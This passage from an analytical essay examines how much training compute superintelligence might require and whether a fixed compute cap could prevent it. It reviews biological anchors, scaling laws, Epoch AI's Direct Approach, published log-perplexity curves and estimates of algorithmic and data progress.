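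Yudkowsky's main argument is that brains, evolution and AI systems use computation so differently that the total for one is almost no guide to the total for another. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but that doesn't imply AGI should arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He adds that knowing something is possible rarely lets anyone predict when it will happen. Some people foresaw nuclear weapons, but not that they would arrive in 1945. He also expected researchers to find a quite different way of building AI before anyone could afford the training runs Cotra described, so he thought her dates were too late.

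Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, defended the method in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the estimates useful as limits. In his view, a very inefficient approach that would probably work gives a rough latest date, and any cleverer approach can only make that date earlier.

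In Yudkowsky's essay, an imaginary Open Philanthropy spokesman makes a similar reply. Its weakness, which the conversation brings out, is that people who don't know how to build something may waste so much computation that they use far more than the biological total. Cotra allowed for this by giving a 10 per cent probability to "none of these".

The two sides disagree less about compute than they seem to. Karnofsky's defence requires only that some enormous run would succeed, while Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against the claim that the smallest successful run is close to any of the anchors. Both can be right, but a cap on training compute depends on the size of the smallest successful run.

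A smaller objection concerns Cotra's adjustment for the gap between nature's designs and engineers' designs. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passed on a comment from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, about the comparisons she used, which included dialysis machines against kidneys and solar panels against leaves. He pointed out that most of them had little to do with machine learning in 2020 and would have given much the same penalty twenty years earlier or later. If he is right, an adjustment meant to describe the algorithms of a particular year barely depends on the year. This weakens the lifetime anchor most, because the adjustment is largest there. It affects the neural-network anchors less, partly because they take their data needs from measurements of real models.

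### The error in the software forecast

Cotra had forecast AGI in the 2050s, but by early 2026 most people in the debate expected it much sooner. Alexander went through the reasons for the difference in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), relying on a 2025 review by John Crox. Cotra had been roughly right about spending and chip prices, but she had greatly underestimated software progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given ability. She assumed gains of about 30 per cent a year, while the later estimate was about 200 per cent, meaning that each FLOP did three times as much as the year before.

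Cotra had said that she spent the least time on this part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, a well-known model from 2012, had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers could not optimise directly for a system that did not exist yet. But AlexNet's performance was an easy target by then, and later research found much faster progress on harder targets.

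The error becomes very large over time. Six years of 1.3-fold gains would lower the medium-horizon median from 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP to about 6 × 10³³, while six years of threefold gains would lower it to about 4 × 10³¹, about 150 times less. The same threefold gains would lower the short-horizon median from 10³¹ to about 10²⁸, less compute than the training run Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030.

Applying such arithmetic to the lifetime median gives a reason for caution. With threefold gains each year, the median would have fallen from 10²⁸ to about 4 × 10²⁵ by 2025. Grok 4, which xAI released that year, used more than ten times as much compute and did not transform the economy. Either the lifetime anchor is too low or, as Cotra had worried, the rate of gains measured on existing models doesn't carry over to a system nobody has built.

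When Crox put the newer figures into an updated version of the model by Tom Davidson, another forecaster, the model gave 2030 as the date for AGI. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had already expected software progress to be faster than Cotra assumed. He also objected that she had entered it as a single value instead of a range, which made the forecast look more certain than it was.

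Well before these reviews, Cotra (2022) revised her own view in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, giving a 15 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036, 50 per cent by 2040 and 60 per cent by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what counted as transformative, had come to think short-horizon training was more likely to be enough, and had seen AI advance surprisingly fast. The first two changes required no new facts about brains or evolution. The first changes the target *K*, and the second moves the estimate towards the short-horizon anchor, whose median is more than three orders of magnitude below the medium-horizon one.

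Alexander thinks later evidence rules out the short-horizon anchor. He cites METR, a research organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. Models can already do most tasks that take a person seconds, and many that take hours, without having become transformative. But task length differs from the horizon in Cotra's formula, which is how much experience a model needs to get a useful training signal. Much of a model's training consists of predicting the next token, which has about the shortest horizon possible, and the resulting models now do work that takes people hours. That seems to favour the short-horizon anchor, although reinforcement learning on longer tasks has also contributed to this ability.

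### What the anchors can bound

The evolution anchor comes closest to being an upper limit. Cotra estimated a roughly 90 per cent chance that this much computation, or less, would have been enough with 2020 methods. But she counted only the computation in nervous systems and assumed that developers would have the data and training environments they needed. An engineer repeating evolution would need further computation to simulate a physical world for the animals to evolve in. Evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP also led only to human intelligence, so the limit applies to superintelligence only if a large number of human-level systems would count as a superintelligence or could build one.

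Such a limit is useful to someone who doubts that any amount of compute would suffice, but a government choosing a cap needs a lower limit on the compute superintelligence would take. The biological estimates are all of amounts that might be enough. Only Cotra's correction for runs that companies had already tried rules out low values, and it isn't based on biology. It also applies only to the methods of 2020. She expected that, with better algorithms, a transformative model might one day need less than the 10²³ FLOP she had ruled out.

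The lifetime total cannot be a lower limit either. It describes one efficient learner, and Carlsmith did not claim that a brain uses the least computation possible. A cautious government could still treat 10²⁴ FLOP as a warning that some future method might need no more than that. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty already sets its limit at that level, for different reasons, but it is too low for a cap aimed only at superintelligence.

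## Estimates from scaling laws and capability trends

The estimates from brains and evolution depend on a guess about how engineers compare with nature. Other forecasters start instead from the measured behaviour of AI models. They fit a curve to existing models, extend it to larger amounts of compute, and look for the point where it reaches the ability they care about. This method works well for log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting the next token, but it is much harder to work out what abilities a given log-perplexity implies.

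### What a scaling law predicts

Researchers find a model's log-perplexity by running it on text it did not see in training and noting the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. They average the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50 per cent would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69. At 40 per cent it would be about 0.92.

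A scaling law is a formula for how log-perplexity falls as training grows. Researchers train many models that differ only in size and in how much data they learn from. The model design, the training procedure, the kind of data and the test text all stay the same. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) and found smooth curves over several orders of magnitude of compute. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula that Epoch AI went on to use:

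*L* = *e* + *a* / *n*^0.34 + *b* / *d*^0.28

*L* is the log-perplexity, *n* is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and *d* is the number of training tokens. The constants *a* and *b* come from the fit. The floor *e* is the log-perplexity that even a perfect predictor would have, because human writing is not fully predictable. The other two terms are the log-perplexity added by having too small a model and too little data. Training takes roughly 6 × *n* × *d* FLOP, so the formula relates log-perplexity to compute.

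If a developer divides compute between model size and training data in the best proportion, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the gap between the model's loss and its floor by about 30 per cent. Halving the gap takes about 90 times as much compute.

The formula holds only while everything else stays fixed. Kaplan's results had encouraged developers to train very large models on relatively little data. Hoffmann's group showed that this wasted compute. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which was four times as large and took about as much compute to train.

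Scaling-law forecasts can be very accurate when the training method is fixed. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that it had predicted the model's final log-perplexity from small models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted GPT-4's score on a set of coding problems, but reported that some other abilities remained hard to predict.

### Why log-perplexity is not an ability

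Log-perplexity is an average over every token in the test text, and most of those tokens are easy to predict. Closing a bracket or finishing a common phrase counts as much as choosing the step on which a proof depends. A model can get the same small reduction in log-perplexity by improving slightly on every token or by getting a few hard tokens right, but only the second might make it better at mathematics.

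Ability can also stay the same while log-perplexity gets worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would have terrible log-perplexity on ordinary text, because it would assign very low probability to every word containing a Z.

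Test scores also complicate these estimates. A model gets credit on a multiple-choice question when it gives the right option a higher probability than any other. Better prediction can raise the probability of both the right option and a tempting wrong one, so the score may stay flat for a long time and then jump. Averaging dozens of tests gives a smoother trend.

That averaging is the forecasters' best argument. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* treats compute as the most important driver of progress and expects performance on general measures to become fairly predictable over short time horizons. This is plausible for the next model or two, but a compute cap meant to block only superintelligence needs a forecast for a system far beyond any model on the curve.

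### The Direct Approach

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed the Direct Approach, which estimates compute requirements from log-perplexity without predicting individual abilities. If a judge cannot tell a model's work from an expert's, the model can presumably do the expert's job. So they asked how much text a judge would have to read to tell the two apart, and worked back from that length to the training compute.

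1. Imagine an ideal judge who knows exactly how likely the expert and the model each are to write any given token. On average, each token the expert writes gives this judge an amount of evidence equal to the model's distance above the floor.
2. The evidence adds up. To reach odds of ten to one, the judge needs a total of about 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten. At a distance of 0.1 that takes 23 tokens, and at 0.001 it takes 2,300.
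3. Real people notice less, so they need more text. Epoch AI polled its own staff on how much more, and used a median of 53 times.
4. The forecaster chooses a task and the length of text it involves. Epoch AI chose writing a scientific paper, since cheap automated science would probably transform the economy. Its range for the length, again from a staff poll, runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with 80 per cent confidence. An average paper has about 5,600.
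5. The length and the slowdown give the distance above the floor that the model must reach, and the scaling law converts that distance into compute.

The middle of the range is about 21,000 tokens. If a human judge needs that many, an ideal judge needs about 400, which implies a distance of about 0.006. By Hoffmann's formula, reaching that distance would take about 10³⁴ FLOP. This is close to the 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, though the two methods share almost no assumptions about the brain.

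The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the result is very sensitive to the length of text. Compute grows as roughly the 6.5th power of the length, so a text ten times as long needs about three million times as much compute. Epoch AI's range of lengths alone spreads the answer over 13 orders of magnitude, which is as large as the gap between Cotra's lifetime and evolution medians. A tenfold change in the slowdown factor has just as large an effect as a tenfold change in length, and Epoch AI calls the slowdown factor perhaps the most subjective parameter, because nobody has reliable data on how quickly trained judges can spot a model's writing.

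### An upper bound, adjusted downwards

Epoch AI describes the result as a soft upper bound. A model that imitates human experts perfectly can do their work, but imitation may take more compute than automating good reasoning requires. For example, a judge can recognise a model by its punctuation or word choice, and removing those differences takes compute without improving the science. Epoch AI thought the bound was probably no more than a few orders of magnitude above the true requirement, provided that models that predict one token at a time remain dominant.

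The required compute could also be higher than the bound. A run of 10³⁴ FLOP extends the formula ten orders of magnitude beyond Chinchilla, and the curve could flatten over that range. The run would also need about 2 × 10¹⁸ tokens, which is several million times the text used for GPT-3 and far more than anyone has.

For its interactive forecast, Epoch AI wanted a central estimate instead of a bound, so it moved the whole distribution towards 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of the largest training run at the time. It multiplied each value's distance from 10²⁵, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7, so an estimate of 10³² FLOP became 10³⁰. The fraction is a judgement about how far the bound overshoots and is not based on an experiment. Epoch AI separately reduced the probability of low values, because runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced transformative AI.

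The 5/7 rule applied to the central figure of 10³⁴ FLOP gives about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP with 2023 methods. By the same arithmetic, 80 per cent of the distribution would lie between roughly 10²⁵ and 10³⁸ FLOP, before the correction for runs that had already failed. Grok 4, trained with an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, falls inside that range.

Epoch AI combined the distribution with forecasts of spending, chip prices and software progress to estimate when transformative AI would arrive:

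| Chance of arrival | Year |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2025 |
| 50% | 2029 |
| 57% | 2030 |
| 85% | 2050 |
| 90% | 2084 |

The first public version, in May 2023, had a median of 2036. Later that year, Epoch AI adjusted the compute estimate, fixed errors in the program and raised its assumptions about spending and software progress, which together moved the median seven years earlier. Epoch AI warned readers that the output did not represent its authors' overall views.

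None of these figures is about superintelligence. The Direct Approach compares a model with human experts, and the best possible result is that nobody can tell them apart. A superintelligence would do far better work than any expert, so a judge might recognise its papers quickly. There are no examples of superintelligent writing to measure a model against, so there is no length of text to enter in the formula.

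### What ten times more compute buys

A forecaster can also skip log-perplexity and estimate how much a model's ability rises with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms and data since a reference date. A run that uses 10²⁵ FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as those of 2023 has an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023 terms.

Scores on exams that many people have taken can be compared in standard deviations. If ability in a field follows a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above the median does better than about 84 per cent of the others. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by about 1.2 standard deviations on the American law-school admission test, 1.0 on the quantitative part of the GRE, a test for graduate applicants, and 1.9 on a calculus exam. On the SAT, for school leavers, the gap was only 0.5. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30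 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, so a tenfold increase raised scores by roughly one standard deviation.

Other evidence gives different rates. The training record of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, suggests two to four standard deviations for each tenfold increase in training compute. A comparison of brain size with IQ among people suggests two to six, but it assumes that a larger brain is equivalent to more training compute, which is doubtful.

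In a profession of two million people, the best person is about five standard deviations above the median. Suppose superintelligence means being another six above that, and a developer starts from a model as good as the best person. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds one standard deviation, the developer would need a million times as much. If it adds six, the developer would need only ten times as much, and a cap on compute would have to allow for both possibilities.

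The larger problem is that standard deviations have no clear meaning this far beyond the human range. On a bell curve, only about one person in 5 × 10²⁷ would be at least eleven standard deviations above the median, and far fewer people than that have ever lived. The curve describes differences between people, so with nobody at that level, we have no examples to show what a further standard deviation amounts to. Ranking models against people fails in the same way. A forecaster can say that ten times more compute takes a model from the thousandth best programmer to the fiftieth, but after first place the forecaster has to imagine the best programmer from a hundred Earths, then from a hundred thousand.

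Tom Davidson's takeoff model, which Epoch AI turned into an interactive tool, uses a different unit, the share of human tasks that AI can perform. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more tasks, including some of the research that improves chips and algorithms, which speeds up AI progress. The model is useful for estimating how fast AI would go from automating a fifth of human work to automating all of it. But the user has to assume how much compute full automation needs, and Davidson based his own assumption mainly on estimates like Cotra's. The unit also ends at 100 per cent, where AI can do everything that people do, and most definitions put superintelligence well past that point.

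All of these methods assume that the relationship between compute and ability, measured across the human range, remains meaningful above the level of the best humans. Even below that level, the relationship is disputed. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overestimate the length of research tasks that AI can complete in practice. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google. By his account, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. His data include little from Anthropic, which had not published comparable figures.

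### OpenAI's log-perplexity figures

Until late 2026 outsiders could only guess at the log-perplexity of the leading models. On 22 November OpenAI published figures for its models since GPT-3.5, in the post by Pachocki that proposed basing shared safety limits partly on log-perplexity. He attached abilities to some of the values:

| Log-perplexity | What appeared, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|
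| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | productive step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | further transformative abilities, of unknown kind |

The last row is a forecast. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose from about 37 per cent at GPT-3.5 to about 47 per cent at a loss of 0.76. This apparently small improvement accompanied the change from a fluent chatbot to a system that can settle open mathematical questions.

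OpenAI had been testing its models on open problems for more than a year. The results came suddenly, after an upgrade to the model at 0.76. Pachocki expects something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027, with models finding simple improvements to pre-training that people have missed.

Pachocki admits that these values were not clear beforehand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, put it more sharply, "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". The table records where abilities appeared, but it would support a prediction only if the pattern so far pointed to the next entry, and Pachocki can't name that entry. He makes a more modest case for the metric, which is that benchmarks go out of date as models master them, while log-perplexity has remained informative from GPT-2 onwards, and large drops in it have repeatedly brought abilities that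 nobody had planned.

### Doubts about the curve

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the published curve. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one.

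Whether the newer rate will last depends on what caused it. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) thinks in *gw's Shortform* that the simplest explanation is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied all the accumulated research at once. That would make the bend a one-time recovery. OpenAI's account is compatible with this. OpenAI mostly credits long-term investment in research and compute, and gives automation a smaller part, though AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. The curve alone cannot distinguish a one-time recovery from steady growth driven by continued investment, or from faster growth driven by AI that increasingly improves its successors.

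Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies trends in AI, worries that the shape itself may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz disagrees but considers it possible, partly because there is little test text. OpenAI also changed its tokeniser, which divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. With longer tokens, a model makes fewer predictions but each is harder, so a better model can have the same log-perplexity as its predecessor. If OpenAI did not correct for this, some of the flat stretch after GPT-4 could be due to the new tokeniser.

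OpenAI took the test text from its own code because the company relies on the resulting numbers in its research. Older models trained mostly on general text do badly on it for reasons unrelated to their overall ability, as Pachocki acknowledges for GPT-2 and GPT-3.

Microsoft made the only direct comparison between companies. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads its AI work, reported that its MAI-2 Base model had a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given Microsoft access to the test text, and both companies use the same tokeniser. Suleyman suggested that companies with different tokenisers could report the average error per byte instead, because a file has the same number of bytes however a model divides it. They would still need to agree on a shared test. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, Google DeepMind researchers raised the more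 basic objection that a low score does not prove that a model's answers are accurate.

### Equal log-perplexity, unequal ability

The strongest evidence against inferring a model's ability from its log-perplexity came from Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling laws paper and is now chief science officer of Anthropic. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026) includes Anthropic's own curve. Kaplan calls log-perplexity an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training, but it leaves out whatever the model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards.

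He compared the log-perplexity of several models with an overall ability score, Anthropic's internal version of an index that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives the figures for OpenAI's models in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
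| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same log-perplexity, but their ability scores spanned 22 points. GPT-4.5 had the best pre-training of the four models but scored lower than two of the others. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also had nearly the same log-perplexity, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this debate, since a limit on log-perplexity would apply to it too, and the score is its own. But the pattern matches OpenAI's experience. Pachocki himself lists advances outside pre-training among the metric's weaknesses, because step-by-step reasoning greatly increases ability without changing log-perplexity.

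Other Anthropic data support Pachocki. An unreleased model from November 2026 had a much lower log-perplexity than its predecessors and an ability score well above that of Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Better pre-training does seem to make better models, but how much better depends on what the developer does after pre-training.

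### From compute to log-perplexity to superintelligence

To set a cap from these data, a government would have to know how much compute a model needs to reach a given log-perplexity. OpenAI did not publish training compute with its curve. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often far less. That is less than a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, released in 2025.

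The unknown floor causes further trouble. Pachocki says that nobody knows how low log-perplexity can go, and that as models approach the floor, smaller improvements will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. The floor also determines the compute. The table applies Hoffmann's exponents to OpenAI's scale and shows how many times more compute a developer would need to move from 0.76 into Pachocki's window, for three invented floors:

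| Floor | To reach 0.70 | To reach 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6 times | 11 times |
| 0.60 | 21 times | 90 times |
| 0.65 | 170 times | 4,700 times |

Hoffmann measured his exponents on different data and with older methods, so the figures only illustrate the problem. The same small improvement could take either one more generation of models or more compute than anyone expects to have by 2030.

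Even if OpenAI could predict exactly what log-perplexity any training run would reach, and a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would end at, say, 0.66, a regulator deciding whether to allow that run would also have to know what a model at 0.66 can do after the best post-training anyone will find for it, and whether that amounts to superintelligence. Models have conversed fluently at 0.99 and produced new mathematics at 0.76, but nobody has grounds for saying that superintelligence would appear at 0.66, at 0.5, or at any other value that a model trained to predict human text can reach.

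## How better algorithms and data lower the requirement

In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a small model that took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 had five years earlier. Epoch AI found that it scored far higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, a test of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions. A fixed cap on training compute would have treated the two models identically, even though developers can get more ability from the same compute every year.

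Forecasters usually express this software progress through effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, then *y* years after the reference date a run of *X* FLOP has an effective compute of *X* × *g*ʸ, and the compute requirement has fallen from *R*(0) to *R*(0) / *g*ʸ. With *g* = 3, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP after two years does as much as 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have done at the reference date.

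The formula assumes that a better method multiplies the value of compute by the same factor in small runs and large ones. Most published estimates make the same assumption, though it is probably wrong for some of the most important improvements.

### Two ways to measure software progress

The more direct way is to fix a level of ability and track the least compute anyone has used to reach it. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B did better with about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, an elevenfold fall that works out to about 46-fold over a year. Aaron Scher, one of the MIRI researchers who drafted the treaty, made this comparison to check a larger study. In that study he took many levels of ability and, at each one, fitted a line through the models that had set a new record for least compute. The slope of each line gives a rate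 of software progress.

The other way is to write down a formula linking ability, compute and time, and fit it to all the models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from Hoffmann's scaling law. They assumed that better methods make each parameter and each training token count for more, by a fixed percentage every year, and estimated the two percentages from published results. Because training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the two gains multiply. If parameters become twice as efficient in a time *u*, and tokens in a time *v*, then effective compute doubles in a time *T* given by

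1 / *T* = 1 / *u* + 1 / *v*

With invented numbers, if *u* is 24 months and *v* is 12 months, effective compute doubles every 8 months.

A statistical model uses more of the data, but if its formula is wrong, its estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress will be wrong too. Fitting lines to the data requires fewer assumptions, but each line may depend on a handful of AI models. Both methods require knowing how much compute was used to train each AI model, which companies often keep secret. They also require a measure of ability that stays useful for years, and most benchmarks don't.

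### The estimates

Ho's group measured the log-perplexity of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. The compute needed for a given log-perplexity halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months, which is close to a threefold fall each year. The ten most predictive of about 90 versions of the formula gave a similar median halving time. In 2025, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also estimated a threefold yearly fall using their own statistical model, according to a 2026 review in Epoch AI's newsletter.

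Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced log-perplexity with a single ability score, which they calculated from the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

ability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is how much ability rises with extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of *k* comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, where Meta changed the amount of compute and little else. The average *k* was 0.168. Among models that set a new record for ability, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed ability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

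Scher's estimates, summarised in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), were much higher. He used models from 2023 to 2025 and measured their ability with an index that averages ten benchmarks. The median of his trend lines was a 16-fold fall each year in the training compute needed to reach a given ability, and an average that gave more weight to the lines he trusted was almost 60-fold. His overall estimate was 20-fold because he also took other people's lower estimates into account.

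| Estimate | Method | Yearly fall in compute needed | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | statistical model, pre-training only | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | statistical model | 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | statistical model | 6× | 1× to 50× across model families |
| Same study | simple regression | 20× | 7× to 40× (95%) |
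| Same study | fitted lines | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Scher, 2025 | fitted lines, median | 16× | none given |
| Scher, 2025 | fitted lines, weighted average | 60× | none given |
| Scher, 2025 | overall judgement | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | overall judgement | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

The interval for the 2024 study comes from a later recalculation with updated data, so it is wider than the original. The last row is the personal estimate of the newsletter's reviewer, who had worked on the 2024 study, and it includes post-training. He considers the evidence poor, but he doubts that several different methods would all show several-fold progress a year by coincidence.

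### Why the estimates disagree

The studies counted different things. The 2024 study covered only pre-training, and only up to 2023. The period Scher studied includes the arrival of reasoning models, so his rates include some efficiency gains specific to post-training.

The sixfold figure depends heavily on *k*. With the Llama 2 models alone, *k* is 0.20 and the compute needed falls fourfold a year. With Llama 3.1 alone, *k* is 0.12 and the compute needed falls 20-fold a year. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out.

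The 2024 formula behind the threefold figure also treats all developers as having equally good algorithms and data at any given moment, although some have much better ones. If those developers also tend to buy more compute, or less, the formula attributes some of their advantage to the wrong cause. Parker Whitfill calculated that correcting for this could make growth as much as nine times slower than the study found.

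A single model can skew a fitted trend line. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed for a given level of performance would fall more than 200-million-fold in a year. More likely, xAI had used far more compute than it needed.

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the Rosetta Stone paper, raised a similar objection to Scher's study. He argued that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, accounted for most of the result. Their developers were widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods by using more compute, so the next models to match them looked like huge advances. He also distrusted the method because its estimates of the yearly fall in required compute ranged from 1.2-fold to more than 19,000-fold, depending on the level of ability.

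When Scher removed the two models and repeated the analysis, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Lines for levels of ability that neither model was first to reach were also steep, at about 16-fold to 26-fold. Shah accepted he had been wrong about the two models, but he still thought the drop in the average was significant for so small a change in the data.

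He had other reasons to think Scher's rates were too high. Developers increasingly tune their models for benchmarks, and benchmark questions leak into training data over time. Newer models also reason at length before answering, which replaces some training compute with inference compute. The newer Qwen model wrote about seven times as much text as the older one on the same set of tests.

By the end, Scher and Shah were close to agreement. Both thought that threefold was too low for the rate at which developers catch up with an existing model. Each forecast the least compute anyone would use to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a year after its release in September 2025. Scher forecast 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold reduction, and Shah forecast 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a 13-fold reduction.

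### A fixed cap after three years

Suppose that governments ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice the estimate for Grok 4, and that everyone obeys. The table shows how much compute developers would have needed, on the day the ban began, to match the largest legal run three years later. The last column shows how long the cap would prevent superintelligence if training it had required 10³⁰ FLOP on that day, a thousand times the limit.

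| Software progress per year | Efficiency gain after three years | Effective compute of a 10²⁷ run | Time to use up a thousandfold margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 27 | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 6.3 years |
| 10× | 1,000 | 10³⁰ | 3 years |
| 60× | 216,000 | about 2 × 10³² | 20 months |

The results differ by almost four orders of magnitude, though the cap is the same in every row. The Epoch AI reviewer's interval of 2-fold to 50-fold alone gives a range about as wide, from 8 × 10²⁷ to about 10³² FLOP of effective compute.

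Governments could instead try to hold effective compute at 10²⁷ FLOP by lowering the cap. If progress were threefold a year, the cap after three years would have to be 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. At tenfold a year it would be 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. At 60-fold a year it would be about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, below the level at which the treaty's monitoring would begin.

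All of this depends on the doubtful assumptions that the rate measured on today's models applies to a superintelligence, that it will last, and that it is the same for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP as for the smaller runs in the data.

### Catching up with a model and going beyond it

Scher measured how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to repeat what another developer has already done. He calls this catch-up progress and distinguishes it from frontier progress, which is how much better the best model becomes when methods improve but compute doesn't grow.

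Catching up with the leader should usually be easier than surpassing it, partly because followers can distil the leader's model. Distillation doesn't help a developer trying to exceed every existing model. Rates of 20-fold or 60-fold therefore probably overstate how fast the compute requirement falls, at least while the cap holds and there is no superintelligence to catch up with.

In 2025, Ho and colleagues came closer to measuring the frontier by looking at models that set new records and leaving out those they knew to be distilled. They estimated that with training compute held constant, better methods alone would raise the best ability score by about 0.3 points a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. The actual rise, with compute growing, was about 0.55 points a year, which is roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If they are right, a cap that stopped the growth of compute would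 slow improvement in the best models to about half its previous pace, so they would take about two years to improve by that much.

Catch-up progress would also matter under a cap, because it would let many more developers build models as capable as the largest permitted ones, and all of those developers could look for better methods.

### How much of the gain is data

DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. If software progress were tenfold a year, it would add up to about a millionfold over that time. The two models differ in many details, but Epoch AI's reviewer doubts that changes in model design could explain a factor that large, and he thinks better data explains much of it. He bases this mostly on *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) by Beren Millidge, who objects to calling every improvement that compute doesn't explain "algorithmic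 progress".

Developers have improved their data in several ways:

- Curation means choosing better text. Early developers trained on web pages with little filtering. Their successors remove duplicates and junk, and they adjust the mix of sources to suit the tasks they care about.
- Synthetic data is text that a model writes for other models to learn from, such as textbook-style explanations or worked solutions. Microsoft's small Phi models are a well-known example.
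- Reinforcement-learning environments are collections of tasks that a computer can score, such as a piece of broken software with tests that pass once the model has fixed it.

OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, including reinforcement-learning environments. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025.

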